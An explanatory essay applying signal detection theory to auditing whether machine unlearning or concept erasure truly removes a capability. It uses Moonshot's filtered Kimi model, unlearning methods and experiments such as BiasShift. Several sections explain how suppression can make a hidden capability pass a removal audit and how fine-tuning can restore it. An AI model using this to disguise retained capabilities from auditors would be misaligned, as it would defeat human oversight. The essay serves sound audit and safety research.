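# Gone or only hidden: signal detection theory as a test of whether a capability has been removed from an AI model

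## Removing a capability from a model, and how the removal is usually checked

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it has learned, without retraining it from the start. Developers may want to remove a capability such as hacking, facts such as one person's medical records, or a visual concept such as a painter's style. For image generators, unlearning is usually called concept erasure. Developers use unlearning when privacy law or copyright requires a deletion, or when a skill seems too dangerous to release.

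Any procedure for checking whether a removal worked (an audit) faces the same difficulty. A model that has stopped showing the target may have lost what it needs to produce or recognise it, in which case the target is gone. But the model may also still hold everything it held before and not show it under ordinary use, in which case the target is only hidden. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer reports one of them, deals with this kind of problem.

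In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights, the files that let outsiders run and modify a model, by early November. Moonshot had first cut cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

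In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) says the tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That 9.5-point difference is about a sixth of the 57 points that separate the unfiltered version from K3, so the effect looks large or modest depending on the comparison.

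None of these ways of counting shows what knowledge the released model retains. It may lack facts about exploitation that the other version has, or it may have most of the same facts but less practice in using them. Either would explain a gap of 9.5 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so both versions probably started with whatever K3 had learned about security.

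### How developers remove a target

Filtering, the approach used for Kimi, removes material before the model learns from it. Its weakness is that a capability can have many sources. Maier recounts that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking skill to security content scattered through general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement-learning mix. The filtered model still solves four in five tasks. General coding skill may give a model much of what it needs to write exploits.

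Once a model exists, the direct equivalent of filtering is to discard it and train again on the remaining data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, call an unlearning method exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained this way. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so retraining twice on the same data gives slightly different models. Exact unlearning is impractical for large language models. Even SISA, a scheme that limits retraining by splitting the data into parts and keeping intermediate checkpoints, has too much overhead at that scale.

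Most practical methods therefore start from the finished weights and fine-tune them on two collections of examples: a forget set, which contains the target, and a retain set, which does not. The basic version, gradient ascent with a retain term, updates the weights θ as follows:

θ_new = θ − η_r ∇L_retain(θ) + η_f ∇L_forget(θ)

L is the loss, a measure of how improbable the correct text is under the model, and the two η are step sizes. The first step lowers the loss on the retain set, as ordinary training does, and the second raises it on the forget set. The second step can keep lowering the log-probability of an answer indefinitely, and the model's other capabilities can break down in the process.

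Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) pushes less hard against an answer as the answer becomes less likely. Write r for the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating gives a downward push on the answer's log-probability of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the push is 1, the same as in plain ascent. With β set to 1, the push has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is ten times less likely, and it fades towards zero as the answer becomes more improbable, however much of the knowledge behind it remains.

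Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains some of a language model's layers so that forget-set text produces internal activity close to a fixed random vector, while retain-set text produces nearly the same activity as before. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify NPO as a method meant to remove a capability and RMU as one meant only to suppress it. They doubt that the evidence supports this distinction, since methods meant to remove a capability often seem to suppress it too.

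An image-generating diffusion model begins with random noise and repeatedly predicts which part of it to subtract, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers each prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods by how they interfere with this process. One method, ESD, fine-tunes the model so that its noise prediction for the unwanted concept (such as "Van Gogh") matches its prediction for a substitute ("artist").

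Other methods skip the repeated training steps and calculate the new weights directly. They work on the layers through which the prompt steers the picture. If W₀ is an original weight matrix in such a layer, the edit looks for a new matrix W that makes

‖W c_erase − W₀ c_substitute‖²

as small as possible, where the two c are the encodings of the unwanted concept and its substitute. This is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) solves it for many concepts at once and limits the disturbance to others. RECE adds a search for encodings that would still call up the erased concept, and erases those too, again in closed form.

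Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) does not change the model's weights, so turning it off restores the original generator. Image generators commonly predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. SLD modifies this guidance during generation to steer the picture away from unsafe content.

### How developers report success

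For language models, the main measure is usually accuracy on the material the model was meant to forget. Ren and colleagues list the common ways to score this: the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right, the overlap between its answer and the correct one, and the probability it assigns to the correct answer. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions, while TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors and their books, uses open-ended ones.

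A second figure gives accuracy on everything else, since a developer could otherwise claim perfect unlearning by breaking the model. TOFU includes questions about the retained fictional authors, real authors and general world knowledge. For image generators, the checks compare picture quality before and after the edit and measure how well pictures match ordinary prompts.

The main measure for image generators is the fraction of outputs that a classifier labels as the target when a developer prompts the edited model for it N times. Kim and Qi call this fraction the erasure success rate, although a lower rate means a more successful erasure.

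Suppose the rate comes out at 4%. Leave aside the pictures in which the classifier sees the target by mistake. Let c be the share of prompts on which the model could produce the target, e the share of those on which it actually does, and h the share of the resulting pictures in which the classifier recognises it. Then

reported share = c × e × h

With a perfect classifier, a measured rate of 4% could mean that the model can hardly produce the target any more (c = 0.04, e = 1), or that it could produce the target every time but almost never does (c = 1, e = 0.04). An imperfect classifier allows more combinations. The developer has one equation with three unknowns, and a larger N only makes the measured rate more precise.

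Language models have the same problem. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that has lost the facts scores about 25% by guessing, and so does a model that has kept them but whose fine-tuning scrambles its choice of letter whenever the topic comes up. Good accuracy on other subjects rules out general damage, but it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

Measuring an answer's overlap with a reference text can also mislead. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in NPO. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, including some paraphrases of the answer that was meant to disappear. The overlap then falls even though the model gives the same information in other words.

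### Three meanings of "gone"

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning works partly because they define "unlearning" differently. They use at least three working definitions, and a model can meet one but not another.

Under the weakest definition of removal, a target is gone if nobody can recover it without changing the weights. Attempts can include clever prompts or switching off an add-on. SLD therefore fails for anyone who runs the model on their own machine, since they can switch it off, though it may pass when users reach the generator only through a company's website. The definition must also exclude inputs that already contain the target. Soft token attacks, for example, optimise the numerical vectors fed into a model instead of choosing words, and Ren and colleagues cite work by Chen and co-workers in which these attacks extracted text that the model had never seen.

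A more demanding definition allows the attacker to change the weights and requires that recovering the capability still be difficult, measured in examples, computing time or money. Difficulty is a matter of degree, and it needs a baseline because a capable model can learn almost anything with enough training. The natural baseline is how difficult it is to teach the same capability to a model that never had it.

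Such a never-learned model, trained without the target from the beginning, is also the yardstick for the third definition: the target is gone if no test can tell the edited model from a never-learned one. Shankar and colleagues call this true forgetting and find that none of the method families they review achieves it. They also give the standard relaxation. For any set τ of possible models,

Pr(edited model in τ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in τ) + δ

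where ε and δ are small numbers that state how much deviation is tolerable. The formula has a direct meaning for an audit. Let τ be all the models that the audit would flag as still holding the target. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an audit that wrongly flags 5% of never-learned models can flag at most about 5.5% of edited ones. No audit, however ingenious, could do much with such a model. But Ren and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees removal for gradient ascent on language models, so the comparison has to be made by experiment, and an experiment needs an actual never-learned model.

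For TOFU, it is easy to make a reference model that never learned the material to be forgotten. TOFU's data describes fictional authors, so a researcher can fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on only the retained ones. The hazardous knowledge in WMDP came from the original training, so a true reference would require repeating that training without the material. Results on TOFU also may not carry over to such knowledge, because facts learned in a brief fine-tuning are easier to separate from the rest of what the model learned, and further fine-tuning of any sort can gradually erase them.

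A model can meet one definition and fail another. Ren and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small amount of related but harmless data can restore supposedly unlearned information, so a model might resist every prompt anyone tries and still fail the second definition. DT, an erasure method in Kim and Qi's survey, trains an image generator to return structurally degraded pictures when a prompt names the erased concept, such as a painter. The edited model would fail the third definition even if recovery took a great deal of effort. A generator that had never encountered the painter would presumably draw an ordinary picture in some other style, so a degraded picture is a sign that the name still has a special effect.

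A model can also match one trained without the relevant data and still have the capability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes close to being an example. Moonshot filtered cyber data out of some stages of training, so for those stages the released model counts as one trained without the data. An unlearning method that started from the unfiltered version and perfectly matched the released model would have reproduced the effect of never training on that data at those stages, but the resulting model would still solve 81% of the exploit tasks. Training without the data does not guarantee that a model lacks the capability when general skills can supply what the missing data would have taught.

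The right definition depends on why someone wanted the target removed. If a person asks a company to delete their records, comparing the model with one that never saw the records is about right. For a hazardous skill in a model that stays on the developer's servers, resistance to prompting may be enough. If the weights are published, the second definition is needed, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot recall them. Moonshot's three scores were all measured without further training, so they don't show how much security data it would take to close the 9.5-point gap.

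## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias

A developer who measures only how often an edited model gives the target response when the target is present can't tell which of several possible causes produced that rate. Signal detection theory also uses the rate at which the model gives the target response when the target is absent. Together, the two rates give separate estimates of how well the model distinguishes target from non-target and how much evidence it takes for the model to give the target response.

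Signal detection theory comes from electronics. The random motion of charged particles produces stray currents in any receiver, and the engineers who developed radar between 1938 and 1945 had to detect enemy aircraft against this kind of noise, as *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* recounts. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) stated the general problem in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a voltage that varies over an interval and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets (1954) applied the theory to people in *The human use of information*, and found that human observers tend towards the behaviour that maximises their expected gain. What people report therefore depends partly on what they stand to win or lose by reporting it.

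Psychologists needed the theory because they repeatedly got results that had two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a case that is close to the removal problem. In the 1950s, researchers found that people needed a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than to report a neutral one. A Freudian explanation was that the mind protects itself by perceiving such words less well. Another is that people saw the words well enough but may have held back, because wrongly reporting a swear word is embarrassing and nobody expects to see one in a laboratory. Counting the reported words can't distinguish between these explanations.

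Mistaking a change in response bias for a change in sensitivity can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a growing reluctance to call an item faulty. Making faults easier to see would then fail to fix the problem.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose a developer wants an image classifier to lose its ability to recognise paintings by Van Gogh. (The numbers in this example are hypothetical, but the formulas are standard.) The classifier computes how much evidence there is that each picture is a Van Gogh. A few untypical Van Goghs yield little evidence, and a few pictures by other painters yield a lot. The Van Goghs form one hump on a plot of how often each amount of evidence occurs, and the other pictures form a second hump at lower amounts of evidence, which overlaps the first.

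The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation, and that the classifier answers "Van Gogh" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of Van Goghs that get this answer, which is the area under the upper curve beyond the criterion. The false-alarm rate F is the share of other pictures that get it, which is the corresponding area under the lower curve. Raising the criterion lowers both rates, and lowering it has the opposite effect. One rate can rise while the other falls only if the overlap of the curves changes.

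To recover the curves from the rates, measure evidence in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the two peaks. Call the distance between the peaks d', so that they lie at +d'/2 and −d'/2, and call the position of the criterion c. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Then

z(H) = d'/2 − c

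z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first, and then adding the two, gives the two basic formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity is d', and a d' of 0 means the classifier can't tell the two kinds of picture apart at all. Response bias is measured by c. A positive c means the classifier is biased against answering "Van Gogh", and a negative c means it is biased towards that answer. The best criterion depends on how serious each error is and how common Van Goghs are, but d' doesn't change with the criterion.

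Suppose the classifier starts with H = 0.93 and F = 0.05. Then d' is 1.48 + 1.64, or 3.12, and c is 0.08, which is almost neutral. The developer runs an unlearning method, retests the classifier on Van Goghs and finds that H has dropped to 0.02. Two very different models could produce that result.

| | Before removal | After: target hidden | After: target gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
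| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | about 0.0000001 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity d' | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0 |
| Criterion c | 0.08 | 3.61 | 2.05 |

In the hidden case, the two curves have not moved, but the criterion has risen so far that only the most obvious 2% of Van Goghs exceed it, along with one in ten million pictures by anyone else. In the gone case, the curves coincide, so the classifier labels 2% of all pictures "Van Gogh", regardless of who painted them.

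The hit rate, which developers usually report, is identical in the two cases. The cases differ only in false alarms on pictures that are not Van Goghs. The classifier that still recognises the painter makes practically none, while the one that can no longer recognise him makes twenty in every thousand pictures. A spotless record on other painters therefore suggests that the capability remains, though a developer might mistake it for a sign of clean removal.

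In the gone case, c rises from 0.08 to 2.05, but most of that rise does not reflect greater reluctance. c measures how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between the two curves, so it also rises when the midpoint drops. Before the removal, the criterion lay 1.64 standard deviations above the peak for other painters. If the Van Gogh curve had slid down onto the other one and the criterion had stayed where it was, both rates would now be 5%. Getting them to 2% takes a rise of only 0.41 in the criterion. The other 1.56 comes from the midpoint, which drops when the Van Gogh curve does.

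Witt and colleagues warn of a related error in perception research, where scientists have assumed that any effect on the criterion must be an effect on the decision. Suppose the unlearning method left the cut-off alone and lowered the evidence for "Van Gogh" by 3.53 standard deviations on every picture. H and F would be the same as if the cut-off had risen by 3.53, and c would be 3.61 either way. This ambiguity matters little when checking a removal, because the curves are as far apart as before in both cases and the classifier still has the information needed to recognise a Van Gogh.

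### The whole curve, and spreads that differ

Each pair of rates belongs to one position of the criterion. Moving the criterion through all its positions and plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen Van Gogh yields more evidence than a randomly chosen picture by someone else. It is 0.5 for a classifier that can't tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. When the two curves of evidence are normal and equally wide,

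AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns positions back into proportions. A d' of 3.12 corresponds to an AUC of 0.986.

On this plot, hiding the target moves the classifier along its old ROC curve towards the bottom left corner, while removing the target flattens the curve onto the diagonal. Every ROC curve of this kind starts in that corner, so the points for the hidden and gone cases have the same height and lie only two percentage points apart, even though they belong to very different curves.

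The assumption of equal spreads may also fail. If it does, d' changes when the criterion moves, even though the curves of evidence stay put. Let s be the standard deviation of the target-absent curve divided by that of the target-present curve. If a researcher plots z(H) against z(F) for several positions of the criterion, the points fall on a straight line with slope s, so the assumption is testable, though only with more than one position. A measure that allows for unequal spreads is

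d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s·z(F))

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, estimated such slopes for three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, the evidence was the average log-probability of the words in an answer, and the task was to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, and as low as 0.52, against about 0.8 for human recognition memory. (Cacioli prints the formula with s in front of z(H), which suits a ratio defined the other way up.)

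For the Van Gogh classifier, the consequences could be large. If the rates start at 0.93 and 0.05 and only the criterion moves, until H is 0.02, then with s = 0.6 the ordinary d' rises from 3.12 to 5.47, as if unlearning had made the classifier more sensitive. With s = 1.5 it falls to 1.94, and an auditor might report that the method had removed a good part of the target when it had removed nothing. In both cases d_a stays constant, at 2.99 for s = 0.6 and 3.09 for s = 1.5. Cacioli's slopes suggest that an inflated d' is the more likely error, but they concern correct and incorrect answers, and unlearning could well change the spread of the evidence too.

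### Two observers

So far the observer has been the edited model, which sorts pictures. An auditor instead sorts models into those that still hold the target and those that don't. The same theory applies, but each of its terms refers to something different.

| | The model as observer | The audit as observer |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | one input, such as a picture | one model |
| Target present | the picture is a Van Gogh | the model still holds the target |
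| Target absent | the picture is by someone else | the model never learned the target |
| Hit | the model labels a Van Gogh as one | the audit flags a model that holds the target |
| False alarm | the model labels another painter's work as a Van Gogh | the audit flags a never-learned model |
| Cut-off | criterion, a product of training and prompt | threshold, the auditor's choice |

Merging the two columns leads to several mistakes, the simplest of which is miscounting trials. Suppose an audit finds that the edited classifier labels 2% of 1,000 Van Goghs correctly, with a margin of error of just under one percentage point. Those thousand trials give a precise estimate of the classifier's hit rate, but they amount to only one trial of the audit. They don't show how often the same procedure would miss a hidden target or flag a never-learned model. To estimate those rates, the auditor needs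 to test a collection of models whose state is already known.

A worse confusion is that a change in the model's criterion can look to an auditor like a loss of sensitivity. Imagine an audit that scores each model by its hit rate on Van Goghs. Unedited models score around 0.93 and models that never learned the capability score, say, around 0.02, so the audit separates the two groups easily. Suppose a developer then edits the first group in a way that only raises the criterion, and their scores also drop to 0.02. Each edited model still has a d' of 3.12 for paintings. But the audit's d' for telling the two groups of models apart has fallen to about zero, and no choice of threshold can restore it because both groups now get the same scores. If the audit had scored each model by its AUC, the edited models would have stayed near 0.986, while the never-learned ones would have been near 0.5.

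When the model is the observer, a d' of zero means that the target no longer affects its responses, but when the observer is an audit, it may only mean that the audit is bad. In terms of detection, exact unlearning as *MUBox* (2025) and others define it requires a d' of zero for every possible audit that compares edited models with ones that never learned the material, so a d' of zero on one audit is very weak evidence of exact unlearning.

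Exact unlearning also doesn't require the edited model's d' to be zero. Van Gogh's brushwork is unusual, so a model trained on many other paintings might partly distinguish his pictures from others without having seen any of his in training. If such a model reaches a d' of 0.8, an edited model with a d' of 0.8 would match it on this measure, while an edited model with a d' of 0 would have lost some ability that didn't come from the Van Gogh data. For simplicity, the worked example uses a d' of zero for the case where the capability is gone.

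When a classifier labels the pictures in an audit of an image generator, its errors affect the result. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026), NudeNet, a program that detects nudity, flagged 1.4% of 1,500 images from a generator edited with RECE. The paper gives exact confidence intervals for its rates, which account for chance in the sample of images but not for NudeNet's errors. The interpretation of the 1.4% depends on whether NudeNet would flag 0.1% or 1.4% of images from a generator that had never learned nudity.

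### How little yes/no counts can show

The table for the Van Gogh classifier gives a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million, which is too low to measure directly in practice. A realistic test might use 1,000 Van Goghs and 1,000 other pictures. If the target is only hidden, the expected result is 20 hits and no false alarms.

The formula for d' then breaks down, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total:

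H = (hits + 0.5) / (target-present trials + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (target-absent trials + 1)

For 20 hits and no false alarms, the corrected hit and false-alarm rates are 0.0205 and 0.0005. The corrected d' is −2.04 + 3.29, or about 1.25. The true value was 3.12, so the corrected estimate is about 60% too low.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, tested this correction by simulating observers with known sensitivity, 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The average corrected d' was below the true value and rose toward it as the number of trials grew. An alternative rule, which adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1, was usually further off and could err in either direction. Under ordinary conditions, the log-linear correction's error is small. With a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was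 2.98. But the error grows as the criterion moves away from neutral, and an edited model's false-alarm rate may be far below 5%, the lowest rate that Hautus simulated.

The direction of the error is unfortunate for an audit. It makes a hidden target look more thoroughly removed than it is.

Even so, twenty hits with no false alarms rule out a complete loss of sensitivity. A classifier with a d' of zero and a hit rate of 2% should produce about 20 false alarms in 1,000 pictures, and its chance of producing none is roughly two in a billion. But the counts don't show how much sensitivity remains. If d' had dropped to 1.25, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%, and a test on 1,000 pictures would still produce no false alarms 62% of the time. With d' intact at 3.12, the same outcome is practically certain.

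Adding pictures by other painters raises the corrected d' slowly. If the hit rate stays the same and there are still no false alarms, the corrected d' is 1.85 with 10,000 of these pictures, 2.37 with 100,000 and 2.85 with a million. The auditor would need about nine million to expect even one false alarm.

The problem is worse if the developer raises the criterion until the test produces no hits and no false alarms. Both corrected rates are then 0.5/1,001, so d' is exactly zero. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers also take d' to be 0 when both uncorrected rates are 0. This is harmless in a psychology experiment when a participant has answered "no" to everything, but an auditor who did the same would certify as gone a target that the developer had only hidden.

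*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had the same problem at the other end of the scale. Language models judged whether they had produced a word pair or received it from outside. They recognised nearly all of their own pairs, so the hit rate stayed near its maximum and d' varied almost entirely with the false-alarm rate. The paper acknowledges that a high d' therefore reflected a model's caution about claiming pairs as its own, and was a poor measure of how well it told the two sources apart.

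Recording the strength of the evidence, rather than only a yes/no answer, solves this problem. Hautus recommends that participants give ratings, since each step on the rating scale acts as a separate criterion and the experiment yields several points on the ROC curve. This is easier with a classifier than with a human participant, because a classifier computes a score for the label "Van Gogh" even when it outputs another label. With 1,000 such scores from each of the two sets of pictures, a fully hidden target gives an AUC of about 0.99, a d' of 1.25 gives about 0.81 and a complete loss gives 0.5, each with a sampling error of roughly 0.01 or less. The same 2,000 pictures now clearly separate the three cases that yes/no counts could barely distinguish. Forced choice, in which the model picks the Van Gogh out of a pair, also avoids the criterion.

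Graded scores can also understate what the model holds, because an unlearning method may scramble the output scores, lowering the AUC there, but leave the model's earlier layers intact. A high AUC is much harder to dismiss as evidence that the model can still detect the target, provided that the two sets of pictures differ only in the target.

### How far researchers have applied this to unlearning

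As of December 2026, no published study appears to report d' and c for a model before and after a removal. The formulas and the problems with extreme rates are well established. The 2% comparison and the separation of model from audit are inferences from those established results, and no experiment has yet tested them as a way to check removals.

The closest of several related studies is *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026). A classifier's final layer adds a constant, the bias term, to the score of each class. The paper shows that lowering a class's bias term far enough reduces accuracy on that class to zero, with the rest of the network untouched. It also raises the question of how to distinguish genuine unlearning from this kind of suppression. Signal detection theory describes the manipulation exactly. If the evidence for a class is defined as its score minus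 the best competing score, changing the bias term shifts the evidence by the same amount for every picture, which moves the criterion but can't change the AUC.

Other work on unlearning uses single parts of the theory. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares its method to memory suppression in people, where repeated efforts not to recall something lower the "discriminability" of the responses that would reveal it. The comparison includes sensitivity but omits the criterion, although a person who has practised not recalling something might just have become less willing to report it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) replaces pass/fail checks with a graded score for the knowledge that remains in a model's internal representations. Its scores correlate with the success of attacks that try to recover the knowledge,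 with reported coefficients between 0.45 and 0.71. That supports using graded scores, but a correlation doesn't give an auditor an error rate, and the auditor would still have to find out where models that never learned the material fall on the scale.

Researchers have used both d' and c to study what models learn. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a model judges from photographs whether damaged buildings are unsafe. The paper argues that ordinary accuracy measures can't distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has become more likely to flag any building. Unlearning poses the reverse problem of distinguishing a model that has lost a capability from one that has become less likely to show it.

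Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether to call a software tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but different response biases. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

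Dong and colleagues' next experiment bears more directly on removal. They made a model readier to act by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity, then trained the unmodified model to imitate this altered copy. In four models from three developers, the training shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, though a small change can't be ruled out. Fine-tuning can therefore rewrite a model's weights and change little except its readiness to respond, which is what an unlearning method would do if it only hid its target. When the researchers trained on correct answers instead, both sensitivity and criterion changed.

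How cleanly sensitivity and response bias separate in an AI model depends on what changes them. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge whether texts were AI-written, after telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. According to the theory, this information should shift a model's criterion but leave its sensitivity (d') unchanged. In 58 of the 72 comparisons, the model was saturated in at least one condition, meaning that it gave the same answer to nearly every text. In the other 14, the criterion moved reliably every time and d' moved in 3. d' also appeared to change in 25 of the 58 saturated comparisons. This suggests a problem for audits, because a model that has just gone through unlearning hardly ever gives the target response and is therefore usually saturated.

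Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, was a poor proxy for the criterion. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that raising it would move the criterion and leave the AUC unchanged. The criterion did move, but the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15 over the full temperature range. The models had not become more knowledgeable, since one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range while the log-probabilities of its right and wrong answers spread further apart.

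## Controlled experiments in which the target is known to be still there

In most audits of unlearned models, nobody knows whether the target is still there, so a finding that it is gone can't be checked. Some researchers get around this by hiding a target themselves, with an edit that is certain to leave it in the model, and then examining the results of the usual tests.

### Subtracting a constant from one class's score

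The simplest of these edits is BiasShift, the lowering of a single bias term in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*. The paper applies it to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The final layer then gives each class k a score, or logit:

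z_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The weights w_k set how much each feature counts towards class k, and the bias term b_k is the same for every picture. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. BiasShift subtracts a constant β from the bias term of the class to be forgotten and changes nothing else.

With β = 15, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.2% to 0%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. The edit took 0.018 seconds, compared with about 33 minutes for retraining without the class. Accuracy on the retained classes was higher after the edit than after retraining or any of the seven published unlearning methods in the comparison.

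Yet the model has lost nothing, since adding the 15 points back restores the original exactly. The class's score drops by the same 15 points for every picture, so only the criterion has moved. A picture now gets the label only if the class originally outscored every rival by more than 15 points.

The small gain on the other classes comes from removing false alarms. BiasShift can change the answer only for pictures that the original model assigned to the forgotten class, so the original model must have produced false alarms on at least 0.6% of the other pictures. But a gain like this doesn't prove that a target is hidden. A never-learned model also scored 0% on the missing class and reached 95.7% on the rest. Its training never rewarded using the missing label, so it may produce as few false alarms as the BiasShift model does. This limits what can be inferred from an absence of false alarms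 in the Van Gogh example, which assumed that a classifier without the capability would still use the label now and then.

Ordinary training on the remaining classes pushes the bias term in the same direction. Let p_k be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. For the standard training loss, the derivative with respect to a bias term is

∂L/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k is the correct class, and p_k otherwise

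Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so each example raises the bias term of its own class and lowers all the others. A class missing from the data is never the correct one, so every step lowers its bias term. The weights don't move in a fixed direction, because their derivative also depends on the picture's features. Optimisers and regularisation complicate this in practice, and the size of the effect varies. Fine-tuning on the nine retained classes brought the forgotten class down to 0% in this paper, but only to 47.7% in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026).

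A lowered bias term also reveals which class the developer removed. The paper scores a model by 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the distance between the forgotten class's bias term and the average of the others. Its scores imply a gap of about 0.03 in the original model, 0.16 in the retrained one and 15 after BiasShift. Anyone who can open the weights file can spot a gap of 15, which is a problem if the identity of the deleted class was supposed to be private.

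Using the gap as a test for hiding would catch BiasShift but miss TS-BGRM, one of the paper's own remedies. TS-BGRM reverses the training signal for the forgotten class's bias term during a short first stage and then repairs the other classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class is again 0%, and the gap is back to about 0.03. But TS-BGRM trains only the final layer, so the features of every picture are exactly what they were in the original model. Judged by the gap, the retrained model looks more suspicious than the TS-BGRM model, which still computes everything it needs to recognise the class.

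Gao and colleagues restricted seven unlearning methods to the final layer in the same way. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, all seven reduced accuracy on that class to at most 0.01%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% originally. These methods can change both the weights w_k and the bias term, so they may do more than move the criterion. They also prove that unlearning by gradient ascent makes the forgotten class's weights point directly away from its own pictures in an idealised network, where all pictures of a class have identical features and the classes are equally far apart.

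In the idealised network, the forgotten class's score ends up lower for its own pictures than for any others, so an auditor who ranked pictures by that score would get an AUC of 0 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance. The score still separates the two groups perfectly, but in reverse order, so an AUC far below 0.5 is evidence that the target remains.

### A network small enough to trace

Even a small image classifier has features that nobody fully understands. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, in which they could follow each feature from input to output. An input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero nine times out of ten, which means that the feature is absent, and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. The network squeezes the list into four numbers, h, and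 tries to rebuild all 16:

h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

E is the encoder, U is the decoder, b holds one bias term for each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sixteen features have to overlap because there are only four dimensions. In the main experiment, feature A and the target, feature B, point in exactly opposite directions, so whatever raises the score for B lowers the score for A.

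To suppress B, the researchers froze the encoder and kept training the rest of the model with an added penalty on the square of B's output. That output fell almost to zero. B still reached h at full strength because the encoder hadn't changed, but the AUC for telling inputs with B from inputs without it averaged 0.505 across 100 models, about what a complete loss of sensitivity would produce.

BiasShift itself leaves the AUC intact, but the AUC collapsed here because of the ReLU. Before the ReLU, the score for B still tends to be higher when B is present, but training has pushed nearly all of the scores below zero, and the ReLU sets those to zero. Recording graded outputs is the usual remedy for uninformative yes/no answers, but it doesn't work when the network discards the grades before the output.

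The researchers then put back B's old bias term, a single number, and left the other suppressed weights as they were. The average AUC rose to 0.815. They set a threshold at the 99th percentile of outputs on separate inputs without B. The restored models then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B, with a false-alarm rate of 1.09%.

These figures also show that the equal-spread assumption fails. The two rates give a d' of about 1.92, while an AUC of 0.815 corresponds to a d' of about 1.27. Averaging over 100 models makes the comparison less exact, but a wider spread of evidence when B is present would produce a mismatch in this direction, and B's strength varies fivefold.

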